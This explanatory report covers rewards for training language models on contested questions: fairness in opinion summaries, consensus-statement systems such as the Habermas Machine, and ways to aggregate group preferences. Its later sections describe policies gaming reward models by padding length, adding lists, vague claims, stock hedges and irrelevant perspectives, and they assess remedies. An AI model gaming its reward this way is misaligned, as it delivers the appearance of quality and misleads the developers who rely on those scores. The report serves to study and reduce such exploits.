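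People compared 30 pairs of summaries and judged FairPO's fairer in 18 and DPO's in nine. They were told to count the share of each side's distinct opinions that a summary mentioned, and to ignore coherence and factual accuracy. A judge model found no loss of fluency, relevance or factuality from training. Prompting alone reduced quality much more, especially for Gemma, whose prompted summaries lost far more of the judge's comparisons than they won.

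*Polarity Calibration for Opinion Summarization* (2024) used reinforcement learning to encourage proportional representation in summaries. One reward falls as the summary's sentiment or political stance moves away from the input's, and others encourage content preservation and fluency. When Li and colleagues adapted the method for comparison with FairPO, it barely changed Llama's scores, and training was too unstable to use on the other two models. They had to drop one part of the original method, so the comparison doesn't fully test it.

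### Predicting who would endorse a statement

Document labels such as "left" or "negative" only roughly indicate whether people would feel fairly treated. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) used people's own ratings instead. Small groups in the United Kingdom wrote their opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, wrote candidate consensus statements, and each participant rated how much they agreed with them.

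A reward model trained on these ratings takes the question, one person's opinion and a statement, and predicts how strongly that person would agree with the statement. For a new group, the system writes 16 candidate statements, predicts every member's agreement with each, combines the predictions into a group score, and returns the statement with the highest score. The predictions aren't used to update the model that writes the statements. That model learned by supervised fine-tuning on candidates that participants had rated highly for quality.

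The group score depends on how the system combines people. Suppose Ana and Ben want to keep the drinking age at 21 and Carla wants 18. Statement A would keep the limit and enforce it better. Statement B would keep it for spirits but allow beer with a meal at 18. Their predicted agreement, from 1 to 7, might be:

| | Statement A | Statement B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 7 | 5 |
| Ben | 6 | 5 |
| Carla | 2 | 4 |
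| Mean | 5.00 | 4.67 |
| Minimum | 2 | 4 |
| People who rank it first | 2 | 1 |

The mean and the ranking select A, while the minimum selects B because it depends only on the least satisfied person's score. The mean and the ranking can also give different results. If Carla's scores were 1 for A and 7 for B, the means would be 4.67 for A and 5.67 for B, so the mean would select B. A ranking rule would still select A because her order of preference hasn't changed.

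Bakker and colleagues used a family of rules that runs from the mean to the minimum:

W = [average of u_i^(1−α)]^(1/(1−α))

Here u_i is person i's predicted agreement and α is the degree of aversion to inequality. At α = 0 the formula gives the mean, and as α grows it approaches the minimum. At α = 1 it becomes the geometric mean, which is 4.38 for A and 4.64 for B in the table, so even this moderate aversion changes the winner from A to B.

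The researchers compared statements selected by the mean, the geometric mean and the minimum, and no rule reliably scored higher than the others on the measure it was meant to maximize. The only clear difference was that the mean produced higher minimum agreement than the minimum rule did. They suspect that statements with high average agreement also please the dissenters. If all 16 candidates are similar, no rule for choosing among them can help a minority much.

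The system as a whole worked better. Groups preferred its statements to those of a Chinchilla model that was only prompted more than 70% of the time, and participants preferred its best statement to the best opinion written by another member 65% of the time. In 40.8% of cases where a question had divided the group, it found a statement that everyone at least somewhat agreed with. When the researchers secretly left some members' opinions out of the input, those members' agreement was 0.47 points lower than the others' on the seven-point scale, but they rated the statement's quality about the same, so the statements reflected particular opinions and not just good writing.

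### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, developed this design into the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. It converts each person's predicted agreement into a ranking of the statements and holds a simulated election. Rankings avoid the assumption that one person's 6 means the same as another's, and they make exaggeration less useful, as with Carla's scores. The election uses the Schulze method, which compares statements pair by pair and prevents near-identical ones from splitting the vote. With only two statements, it amounts to a majority vote. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026), an essay on the system, notes that a different voting rule could be chosen to amplify minority voices.

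Participants then criticise the winning statement, and the system writes and selects a revision. The researchers ran several experiments with 5,734 people in total. Their main comparison was with human mediators, whom they had trained and offered a bonus for winning statements. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time. Its statements were longer, at 126 words against 105, but people endorsed them more strongly even after controlling for length. Outside raters found them clearer and more informative, but saw no measurable difference in whether they summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view.

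The process also raised agreement within groups by about eight percentage points, while agreement didn't change in groups whose members only read one another's opinions. Opinions shifted somewhat more often towards the larger side, with the initial majority growing in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%.

To estimate each camp's influence on the text, Tessler and colleagues used embeddings to place opinions and statements on a line from "disagree" to "agree". Minorities made up 29% of the groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. This is encouraging, but the weights only measure stance, so they can't show whether the minority's reasons survived. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) adds that the result holds only on average and guarantees nothing to any particular minority.

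Endorsement is also a different aim from coverage. In OvertonBench, people judge whether an answer represents their view, so they can say yes to an answer they disagree with. But all three people in the example could endorse "Fewer young people should die on the roads", which conveys none of their positions. In an example from Bakker and colleagues, one of three participants wanted lower speed limits in general, citing pollution, fuel and road deaths, and another wanted some of the limits in built-up areas reduced to prevent accidents. The statement was that the present limits were appropriate, enforcement should be stricter, and the public should be educated about pollution and fuel. It may be a reasonable compromise, but a reader couldn't tell from it that two of the three had wanted some limits lowered.

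Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement may describe a range of opinions, and that people may endorse it as a fair account of a settled disagreement, but the training doesn't require this. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* warns that with much larger groups, optimising for endorsement might produce short, bland statements. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a more basic objection from the scholar Volpe, that Habermas himself didn't think deliberation should aim at consensus. Generative social choice is closer to Overton pluralism. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) describes it as producing a set of statements that represents participants proportionally, instead of one statement that all of them accept.

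### Equal or proportional space

Suppose 100 people comment on the drinking age, with 90 wanting it set at 21 and 10 wanting 18, and a summary of their comments has 200 words. Equal representation gives each group 100 words. Proportional representation gives the majority 180 words and the minority 20, which is barely enough for a position and a reason. If only three of the 100 wanted 18, proportional representation would give them six words.

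The argument for proportion is that a summary should reflect what it summarises. *Bias in Opinion Summarisation from Pre-training to Adaptation* (2024) argues that if 70% of the input comes from one side, a summary split 50/50 is unfair. A reader of the equal summary above could easily conclude that opinion is evenly divided. In one of FairPO's published samples, a model trained with ordinary DPO wrote that a tablet had "generally positive reviews", while the FairPO version called the reviews "mixed". The researchers don't print the reviews, but if most were positive, the summary that is fairer by their measure is also more misleading.

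Defenders of equal space argue that it helps readers understand a dispute, because the number of people in a camp doesn't determine how good its reasons are, and unfamiliar reasons often take longer to explain. *Fairness for Whom?* (2021) traces the principle to the moral idea that undeserved inequalities should be redressed. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found such an inequality when models summarised 1,000 opinions at a time. Every model represented the opinions of self-described minorities less well than other opinions.

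Both rules count people or groups without weighing evidence. Equal space can therefore create false balance, which Stray lists among the reasons people gave for disapproving of AI answers. He describes it as suggesting that both sides can be right when the evidence is lopsided or when serious harms need more weight. Proportional space doesn't solve this, because if 90 of the 100 commenters wrongly believed that alcohol can't harm a developing brain, the error would get 90% of the summary. Evidence should determine how the text treats each side of a factual claim, but the choice between equal and proportional space remains for questions without comparable evidence, such as whether 18-year-olds deserve the rights of adults.

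When groups get equal space, each view's share also depends on how the groups are defined. In the drinking age example from the first section, the case for 21 gets half the space if the groups are the two camps, but only a third if they are the six perspectives, because two of the six support it. Proportional space avoids this problem but assumes that the people who commented resemble the people whose views matter.

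Despite its name, Equal Coverage follows neither rule. Suppose 90 commenters want a drinking age of 21 and all cite road deaths, while ten want 18, five citing adulthood and five citing supervised drinking. A summary with one sentence for each argument gives every comment a coverage of 1/3, so it scores a perfect 0. Yet a tenth of the commenters get two thirds of the space. Dropping the sentence on supervised drinking would give each camp equal space but worsen the score to 0.125. In this case the measure rewards giving each camp space in proportion to its number of distinct arguments, which suits a survey of perspectives better than a report of public opinion.

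Rules for combining endorsements also differ in how much weight they give each group. A mean weights each person equally, so larger groups count for more, while a minimum lets one dissenter outweigh everyone else. The Habermas Machine's revised statements gave the minority a weight of 0.36 when its average share was 29%, which is between proportional influence and an equal split.

Much of the conflict arises because a summary's space is used both to explain a view and to indicate how many people hold it. The summary could instead state how common a view is in a few words, such as "about one commenter in ten." A developer could then guarantee each camp enough room for its reasons and divide the rest in proportion. With a floor of 40 words each, the 90/10 split would give 148 words to the majority and 52 to the minority. *Fair Abstractive Summarization of Diverse Perspectives* (2023) allows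 such compromises because its definition of fairness accepts any target distribution a user chooses. But Equal Coverage can't check the stated numbers, because no single comment implies what most commenters think. A reward would need a separate test that compares phrases such as "most" and "one in ten" with the actual counts.

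## How length, lists and stock phrases earn reward, and what reduces it

The table compares the rewards described so far. It lists an exploit as observed only if a training run produced it. The exploits listed as possible are inferred from how each reward works.

| Reward | Source of perspectives | What it scores | Fairness term | Charge for extra text | Exploits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's written principles | The judge model's own knowledge | A whole answer, compared with another | Only what the wording implies | None described | Observed: stock reassurance in safety training. Possible: stock mentions of disagreement |
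| Google's reward model | Writers of 300 rated answers | A whole answer | Implicit in the ratings | None, though the examples were short | Possible: false details that look well sourced |
| OP-GRPO | Lists written mostly by GPT-4 | Each entry in a list | None | For repeats only | Observed: growing length without the uniqueness term. Possible: irrelevant entries |
| MoReBench rubrics | Experts in moral philosophy | Each criterion | None | A few criteria against tangents | Observed with medical and science rubrics: credit for half-met criteria. Possible: bare mentions |
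| MultiRole-R1 | Roles that the model proposes | The roles' choices and the wording | None | None | Possible: one argument in varied words |
| Darling | None | Difference from other answers, times quality | None | None | Observed in mathematics with a wording measure: added reflections. Possible: one-sided answers |
| FairPO | The documents to summarise | Support for each group's documents | The whole score | None | Possible: sentences that represent nobody |
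| Habermas Machine | Participants' own opinions | Each person's predicted agreement | The rule for combining people | None described | Possible: bland statements |

Most of the exploits were observed on tasks other than contested questions. The reason to expect them in multi-perspective answers therefore comes partly from research on ordinary reward models, which have long rewarded form over content.

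### Length and lists in learned reward models

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model with learned rewards on three datasets: general questions, technical questions and conversations. Answers to general questions grew from 100 tokens to 230. To find out whether answers had also improved, the researchers compared those of similar length from before and after training. Only 2% of the gain in reward remained for general questions, 27% for conversations and 53% for technical questions, and the rest came from writing longer answers.

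They then replaced the learned reward with one that considered only length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

With a target of 156 tokens, a reward based only on length gives 0.5 to a 78-token answer and 1 to a 156-token answer. A panel of simulated annotators preferred answers from a model trained on this reward to the starting model's 56% of the time on general questions and 64% of the time on conversations. With the learned reward, the figures were 58% and 63%.

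Even if the simulated annotators like long answers, that can't be the whole explanation. Picking the longest of eight samples from the starting model produced even longer text on both datasets, but the win rates were only 48% and 52%. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for drift discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy had to lengthen its answers with description. The bias toward length is hard to remove cleanly because longer answers can contain more real information.

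Lists and bold type have a similar effect. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, removed a particular format from answers and had models choose between the versions with and without it. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with a list 76% of the time and the version with bold type 90% of the time. People also tended to prefer longer answers with lists and bold type, but usually less strongly than GPT-4 did.

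A reward model can learn to prefer lists from very little data. Zhang and colleagues trained one without any lists in its data, and it chose the list version 51% of the time. When they added comparisons that favoured lists, making up 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%. Policies trained online, where the reward model keeps scoring the policy's latest answers, then exploited the bias more than a policy trained on a fixed set of comparisons. The researchers' explanation is that a policy can change its formatting more easily than it can improve its content. GRPO also works online.

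### Vague answers and human preferences

Superficial listing is closer to a third bias, towards vagueness, which *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) defines as a preference for many non-specific claims over a few specific ones. In the paper's example, the specific answer explains that exercise reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague answer says that exercise helps with weight, improves body composition, supports health and enhances well-being. It covers more topics but explains none of them, like the list of labels on the drinking age.

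The researchers made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, list structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, they collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs. They then compared the majority choice with the choices of four reward models and three commercial models acting as judges. The models preferred structured answers 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1% of the time. Across all five features, their choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs.

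The reward models' rankings differed from people's on only about 15% of the structure pairs, because people liked lists too, but on more than half of the vagueness pairs. A developer who wants to discourage superficial listing should therefore focus more on the content of each bullet point than on the use of bullet points. The vagueness questions all concerned language-processing research, where specific answers are usually available, so the size of the bias on moral and political questions is unknown.

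The reward models may have exaggerated a pattern in their training data. In a sample of that data, when only one of two answers had a list, the annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time. On the controlled pairs, the five features had an average correlation of −0.12 with human preferences and +0.36 with a reward model's preferences.

Tests from 2026 check whether reward models favor form over content. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses the hard setting of RM-Bench, a reward model benchmark, where the correct answer is shorter or plainer than the incorrect one. *BiasReducer* (2026) adds pairs in which people prefer the shorter or less heavily formatted answer, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts features as small as paragraph breaks and exclamation marks. A similar test for contested questions could pair the two-sided answer on the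 drinking age, in plain prose, with the list of labels, in bold bullet points. A reward model that scored the list higher would be unsuitable for training.

### Which exploits carry over

Padding carries over most directly between coverage rewards and learned reward models. Extra text never lowers a coverage score, and a learned reward model may favour it whether or not it matches a perspective. A developer who combined the two rewards would be rewarding the same padding twice.

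Enumeration benefits from both preferences that Bharadwaj and colleagues measured, for list structure and for many non-specific claims.

Near-duplicates are easier to control because software can compare the entries in an answer with one another, but the quality of that comparison matters a great deal. Adapting the embedding model improved OP-GRPO's matching accuracy by only 3.5 points. Yet when Fu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy with the unadapted matcher, it scored 42.0 for coverage on questions with five references, compared with 54.6 with the adapted one. Small errors in a reward can have large effects on the policy because they recur throughout training.

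Irrelevant but distinct views are the least studied. Neither Bharadwaj and colleagues' five features nor OP-GRPO's uniqueness term measures whether a point is relevant.

Phrases such as "experts disagree" and "it depends on your values" can gain or lose reward. Reward models tend to score vague answers higher, but they can also favour confident wording, so explicit uncertainty may lower the score. Vague wording can still be confident, as in the claims about exercise. Empty hedging is therefore most likely to earn reward when the reward specifically credits it, for example by checking whether an answer acknowledges opposing views.

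### Length penalties

The simplest remedy is to penalize every token. On contested questions, this can favor labels over explanations even more. Suppose a label takes three tokens, an explanation takes 40, and each earns 1/6 of a point if a mention is enough. Six labels and six explanations both earn 1 point. With a penalty of 0.2 points per 100 tokens, the labels score 0.96 and the explanations 0.52. In a group with one answer of each kind, the answer with labels now gets an advantage of +1, whereas the two tied before.

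The same length penalty is less harmful if the criteria require explanations. Each explanation adds 0.17 to the reward and the penalty subtracts 0.08, so including it still raises the total. If the penalty is above about 0.42 points per 100 tokens, adding an explanation lowers the total.

In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, a length penalty stopped the reward from rising on two of the three datasets. On the third, it shortened answers from 94 to 72 tokens, but simulated annotators preferred the shorter answers to the ordinary policy's only 44% of the time.

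A penalty can also move the problem elsewhere, as Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, showed with GRPO. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a learned reward and three strengths of length penalty, repeating each run four times. The table compares no penalty with the strongest one:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
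| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only that and length would have considered the penalty a success. Without the penalty, confidence and open-ended accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, which suggests that the penalty caused them to change.

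Lamparth and colleagues note that penalising length discourages hedging. On a contested question, some hedges are informative, such as those that say how many people hold a view or how strong the evidence for it is. A length penalty could remove these along with the empty ones. The experiment used factual questions, so it doesn't show how often this would happen on contested ones.

### Separating length from quality

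A developer can instead try to remove the bias from the reward model. Zhang and colleagues trained one that gives each answer two scores, r_A for quality and r_D for format. The sum of the two has to predict which answer people preferred. A second loss term assigns the influence of format to r_D:

format loss = |correlation of r_A with format| − correlation of r_D with format

Here "format" is a count, such as the number of list items. Minimising this loss pushes the first correlation towards 0 and the second towards 1. Discarding r_D should then leave a score that depends less on formatting.

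The method reduced the preference for bold type from 89% to 56%, but accuracy on the chat section of RewardBench, a standard benchmark for reward models, fell from 98.3% to 84.2%. Few answers contain bold type, so many training batches had nothing to correlate. When the researchers grouped the answers that contained it and skipped the extra loss elsewhere, accuracy recovered to 98.0% and the preference stayed low at 54.5%. Deleting every comparison that contained bold type or lists worked less well, removing 57% of the data and lowering accuracy in all four sections of the benchmark.

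Balancing the data for length had a similar drawback in Singhal and colleagues' experiments. On general questions, it eliminated the positive correlation between length and reward but lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

Length is hard to separate from coverage, because explaining more perspectives takes more words. If the rated answers explain one, two and four perspectives in 40, 80 and 160 words, length and coverage are perfectly correlated, so a score that doesn't correlate with length doesn't correlate with coverage either. Separating the two would require data that includes long answers explaining one perspective and short answers explaining several.

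*One Bias After Another* (2026) adopts a better goal for mathematics. The score may vary with length overall, but it shouldn't favour a wrong answer just because it's wordy. For contested questions, this would mean comparing answers that give the same reasons in different numbers of words. The paper also cites evidence that existing corrections often go too far and harm performance.

Lamparth and colleagues found that a published method for removing length bias overcorrects. Across all answers in one test set, it reduced the average correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models favoured shorter ones after the correction, and three of them were more biased than before. GRPO compares answers to the same prompt, so this bias is the one that would affect training.

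### Counterfactual training pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to train reward models not to reward certain faults. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given fault, had GPT-4o add the fault to the rejected answer, and kept the preferred answer unchanged. On a question about the drinking age, a developer could add ten vague considerations to a one-sided answer and train the reward model to prefer the two-sided answer.

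Further training on these pairs reduced disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change on RewardBench. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness but only 3.4 for length. It rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery. The models' preference for structured answers had already matched people's, so the training made them score lists too low.

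That is a drawback for multi-perspective answers, where a list is often the clearest layout. It would be safer to include pairs in which a well-reasoned list beats vague prose. The method also covers only the faults that someone has thought to write into a pair, and defensive criteria in a rubric have the same limit.

### A charge for unmatched perspectives

None of the remedies above checks whether a perspective is relevant. A rule-based reward can do so by subtracting a charge c for each entry that matches no reference. If a match earns g and an entry has probability p of matching, adding the entry pays only when

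p · g > (1 − p) · c

In OP-GRPO, a further match on a question with five references usually adds 0.3 points to the reward. An entry with a 10% chance of matching gains 0.03 points on average. With a penalty of 0.05 for each unmatched entry, it also loses 0.045 on average, so the policy earns more reward by leaving it out. An entry with a 30% chance gains 0.09 and loses 0.035, so it is still worth including. A small penalty can therefore discourage guesses that are unlikely to match without discouraging every uncertain one.

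The same penalty applies to relevant views that are missing from the list. Suppose some people oppose a limit of 21 because police enforce it unevenly, and lists like GPT-4's include this kind of objection only 5% of the time. Mentioning the objection gains 0.015 and loses 0.0475 on average, so training removes it, however well the answer explains it. The penalty most affects valid views that such lists tend to omit.

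### The length allowance from TREC

Researchers faced the same problem more than twenty years ago. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology ran a question-answering competition as part of TREC, its Text Retrieval Conference. Some questions, such as "Who is Christopher Reeve?", had no single answer. Human assessors listed the facts that a good response might contain and checked which ones each system had found.

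Recall alone was useless as a score, as Voorhees, in *Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, explained in 2003, because a system could get full marks by returning the entire document collection. Measuring precision required counting every fact in a response, including those not on the list, and the assessors found this unworkable. Voorhees therefore used length as a rough substitute. A response could have 100 characters, not counting spaces, for each listed fact that it contained:

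allowance = 100 × matched facts

precision P = 1 if the length is within the allowance, and allowance / length otherwise

F = (β² + 1) · P · R / (β² · P + R)

R is recall, and β states how many times as important recall is as precision. Applied to perspectives, with five references, the formula gives:

| Answer | Recall | Precision | F, β = 5 | F, β = 3 | F, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four matches, 400 characters | 0.8 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
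| Four matches, 1,600 characters | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Three matches, 300 characters | 0.6 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

When its length is quadrupled, the first answer loses only 0.07 points with β at 5, but more than half its score with β at 1. The long answer outscores the brief one with three matches only when β is above about 2.7, so a policy trained with β at 3 or 5 would learn to write another 1,300 characters to include one more perspective.

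Whether that is a good trade depends on the reader. Someone preparing for a debate might want the extra text in case it contains an argument they had missed, but the 300 characters would be better for a reader who wants a quick idea of the dispute.

Voorhees called TREC's recall weight of 5 arbitrary, though it reflected the importance that assessors gave to content. At that weight, a system averaging 936 characters per response ranked first and one averaging 165 ranked fourth. When precision counted for more, the system with the shorter responses ranked first. According to Lin and Demner-Fushman (2005), in *Automatically Evaluating Answers to Definition Questions*, the organisers later decided that 5 favoured recall too heavily, and they used 3 in 2004.

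The allowance discourages padding but not listing labels. The list of labels from the first section has 158 characters and four matches on the lenient count. Its allowance is 400 characters, so its precision is 1, although six of its ten labels match nothing. The two-sided answer has 240 characters and an allowance of 200, so its precision is 0.83. The list has higher recall and precision, so it gets a higher combined score for any value of β. If a label needs a reason to count as a match, the list scores 0.

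When answers come as separate entries, software can count them instead of using length. In *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*, Voorhees scored questions that asked for a list, such as the books of Franz Kafka, on precision and recall, weighted equally. Precision was the number of distinct correct items divided by all the items returned, so wrong items and duplicates both lowered the combined score. The short drinking-age list from the OP-GRPO example, with three matches among four entries, would score 0.67, and the padded list, with four matches among ten, would score 0.53. OP-GRPO's own reward ranks the padded list higher.

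TREC also had a partial solution for valid views missing from the main list. Assessors marked some facts as vital and others as acceptable. An acceptable fact didn't count towards recall, but it raised the length allowance by 100 characters, so including it had little effect on the score. Assessors also built the lists partly from the responses of all the competing systems, so a system could contribute a fact that nobody had anticipated.

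A developer could do the same with perspectives by collecting unmatched entries from many sampled answers, having people judge them, and adding the valid ones to the list as acceptable. This takes human time, and TREC 2004 had only 65 such questions, while OP-GRPO trained on 12,000 prompts. People could review a sample, but a model would have to judge the rest, and the policy could exploit that model's mistakes.

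### A judge not used in training

Regrading answers with an independent judge can reveal that a policy has learned to exploit its training judge. For example, when the panel of three models regraded answers against medical and science rubrics, much of the credit given by a weak judge proved false. This check takes fairly little extra compute, because the independent judge scores only a sample of the answers produced in training.

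Independence between judges is hard to achieve, though. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested three commercial models from different companies, and as a group the models favoured vague answers more than people did. They also chose flattering answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A second judge with the same preferences would confirm the first judge's mistakes.

Developers often test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on such a set can reliably distinguish a fix that works from one that moves the bias elsewhere or overcorrects, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The same corrected reward can have any of these effects, depending on the model training starts from. They surveyed 30 published works on reducing bias and found none with enough evidence to establish success. Twelve showed that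 the resulting policy had improved, but they didn't track enough other biases.

They advise testing the answers a policy produces under the new reward, with at least two different starting models, and measuring changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as quality. A full training run isn't always necessary, since a developer can sample many answers and examine the ones with the highest reward. For a coverage reward, it would make sense to also measure the share of relevant entries, the number of words given to each perspective, and the accuracy of factual claims.

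Human ratings are still a useful check, but people like lists and long answers too. Zhang and colleagues found weaker format biases in a dataset that GPT-4 had scored on specific qualities such as truthfulness and helpfulness, and they suggest that asking about specific qualities may be the reason. Likewise, people rating an answer on the drinking age could say, for each perspective, whether they now understand why someone holds it. A perspective that the answer named but didn't explain would fail this test, even if the rater liked the list as a whole.
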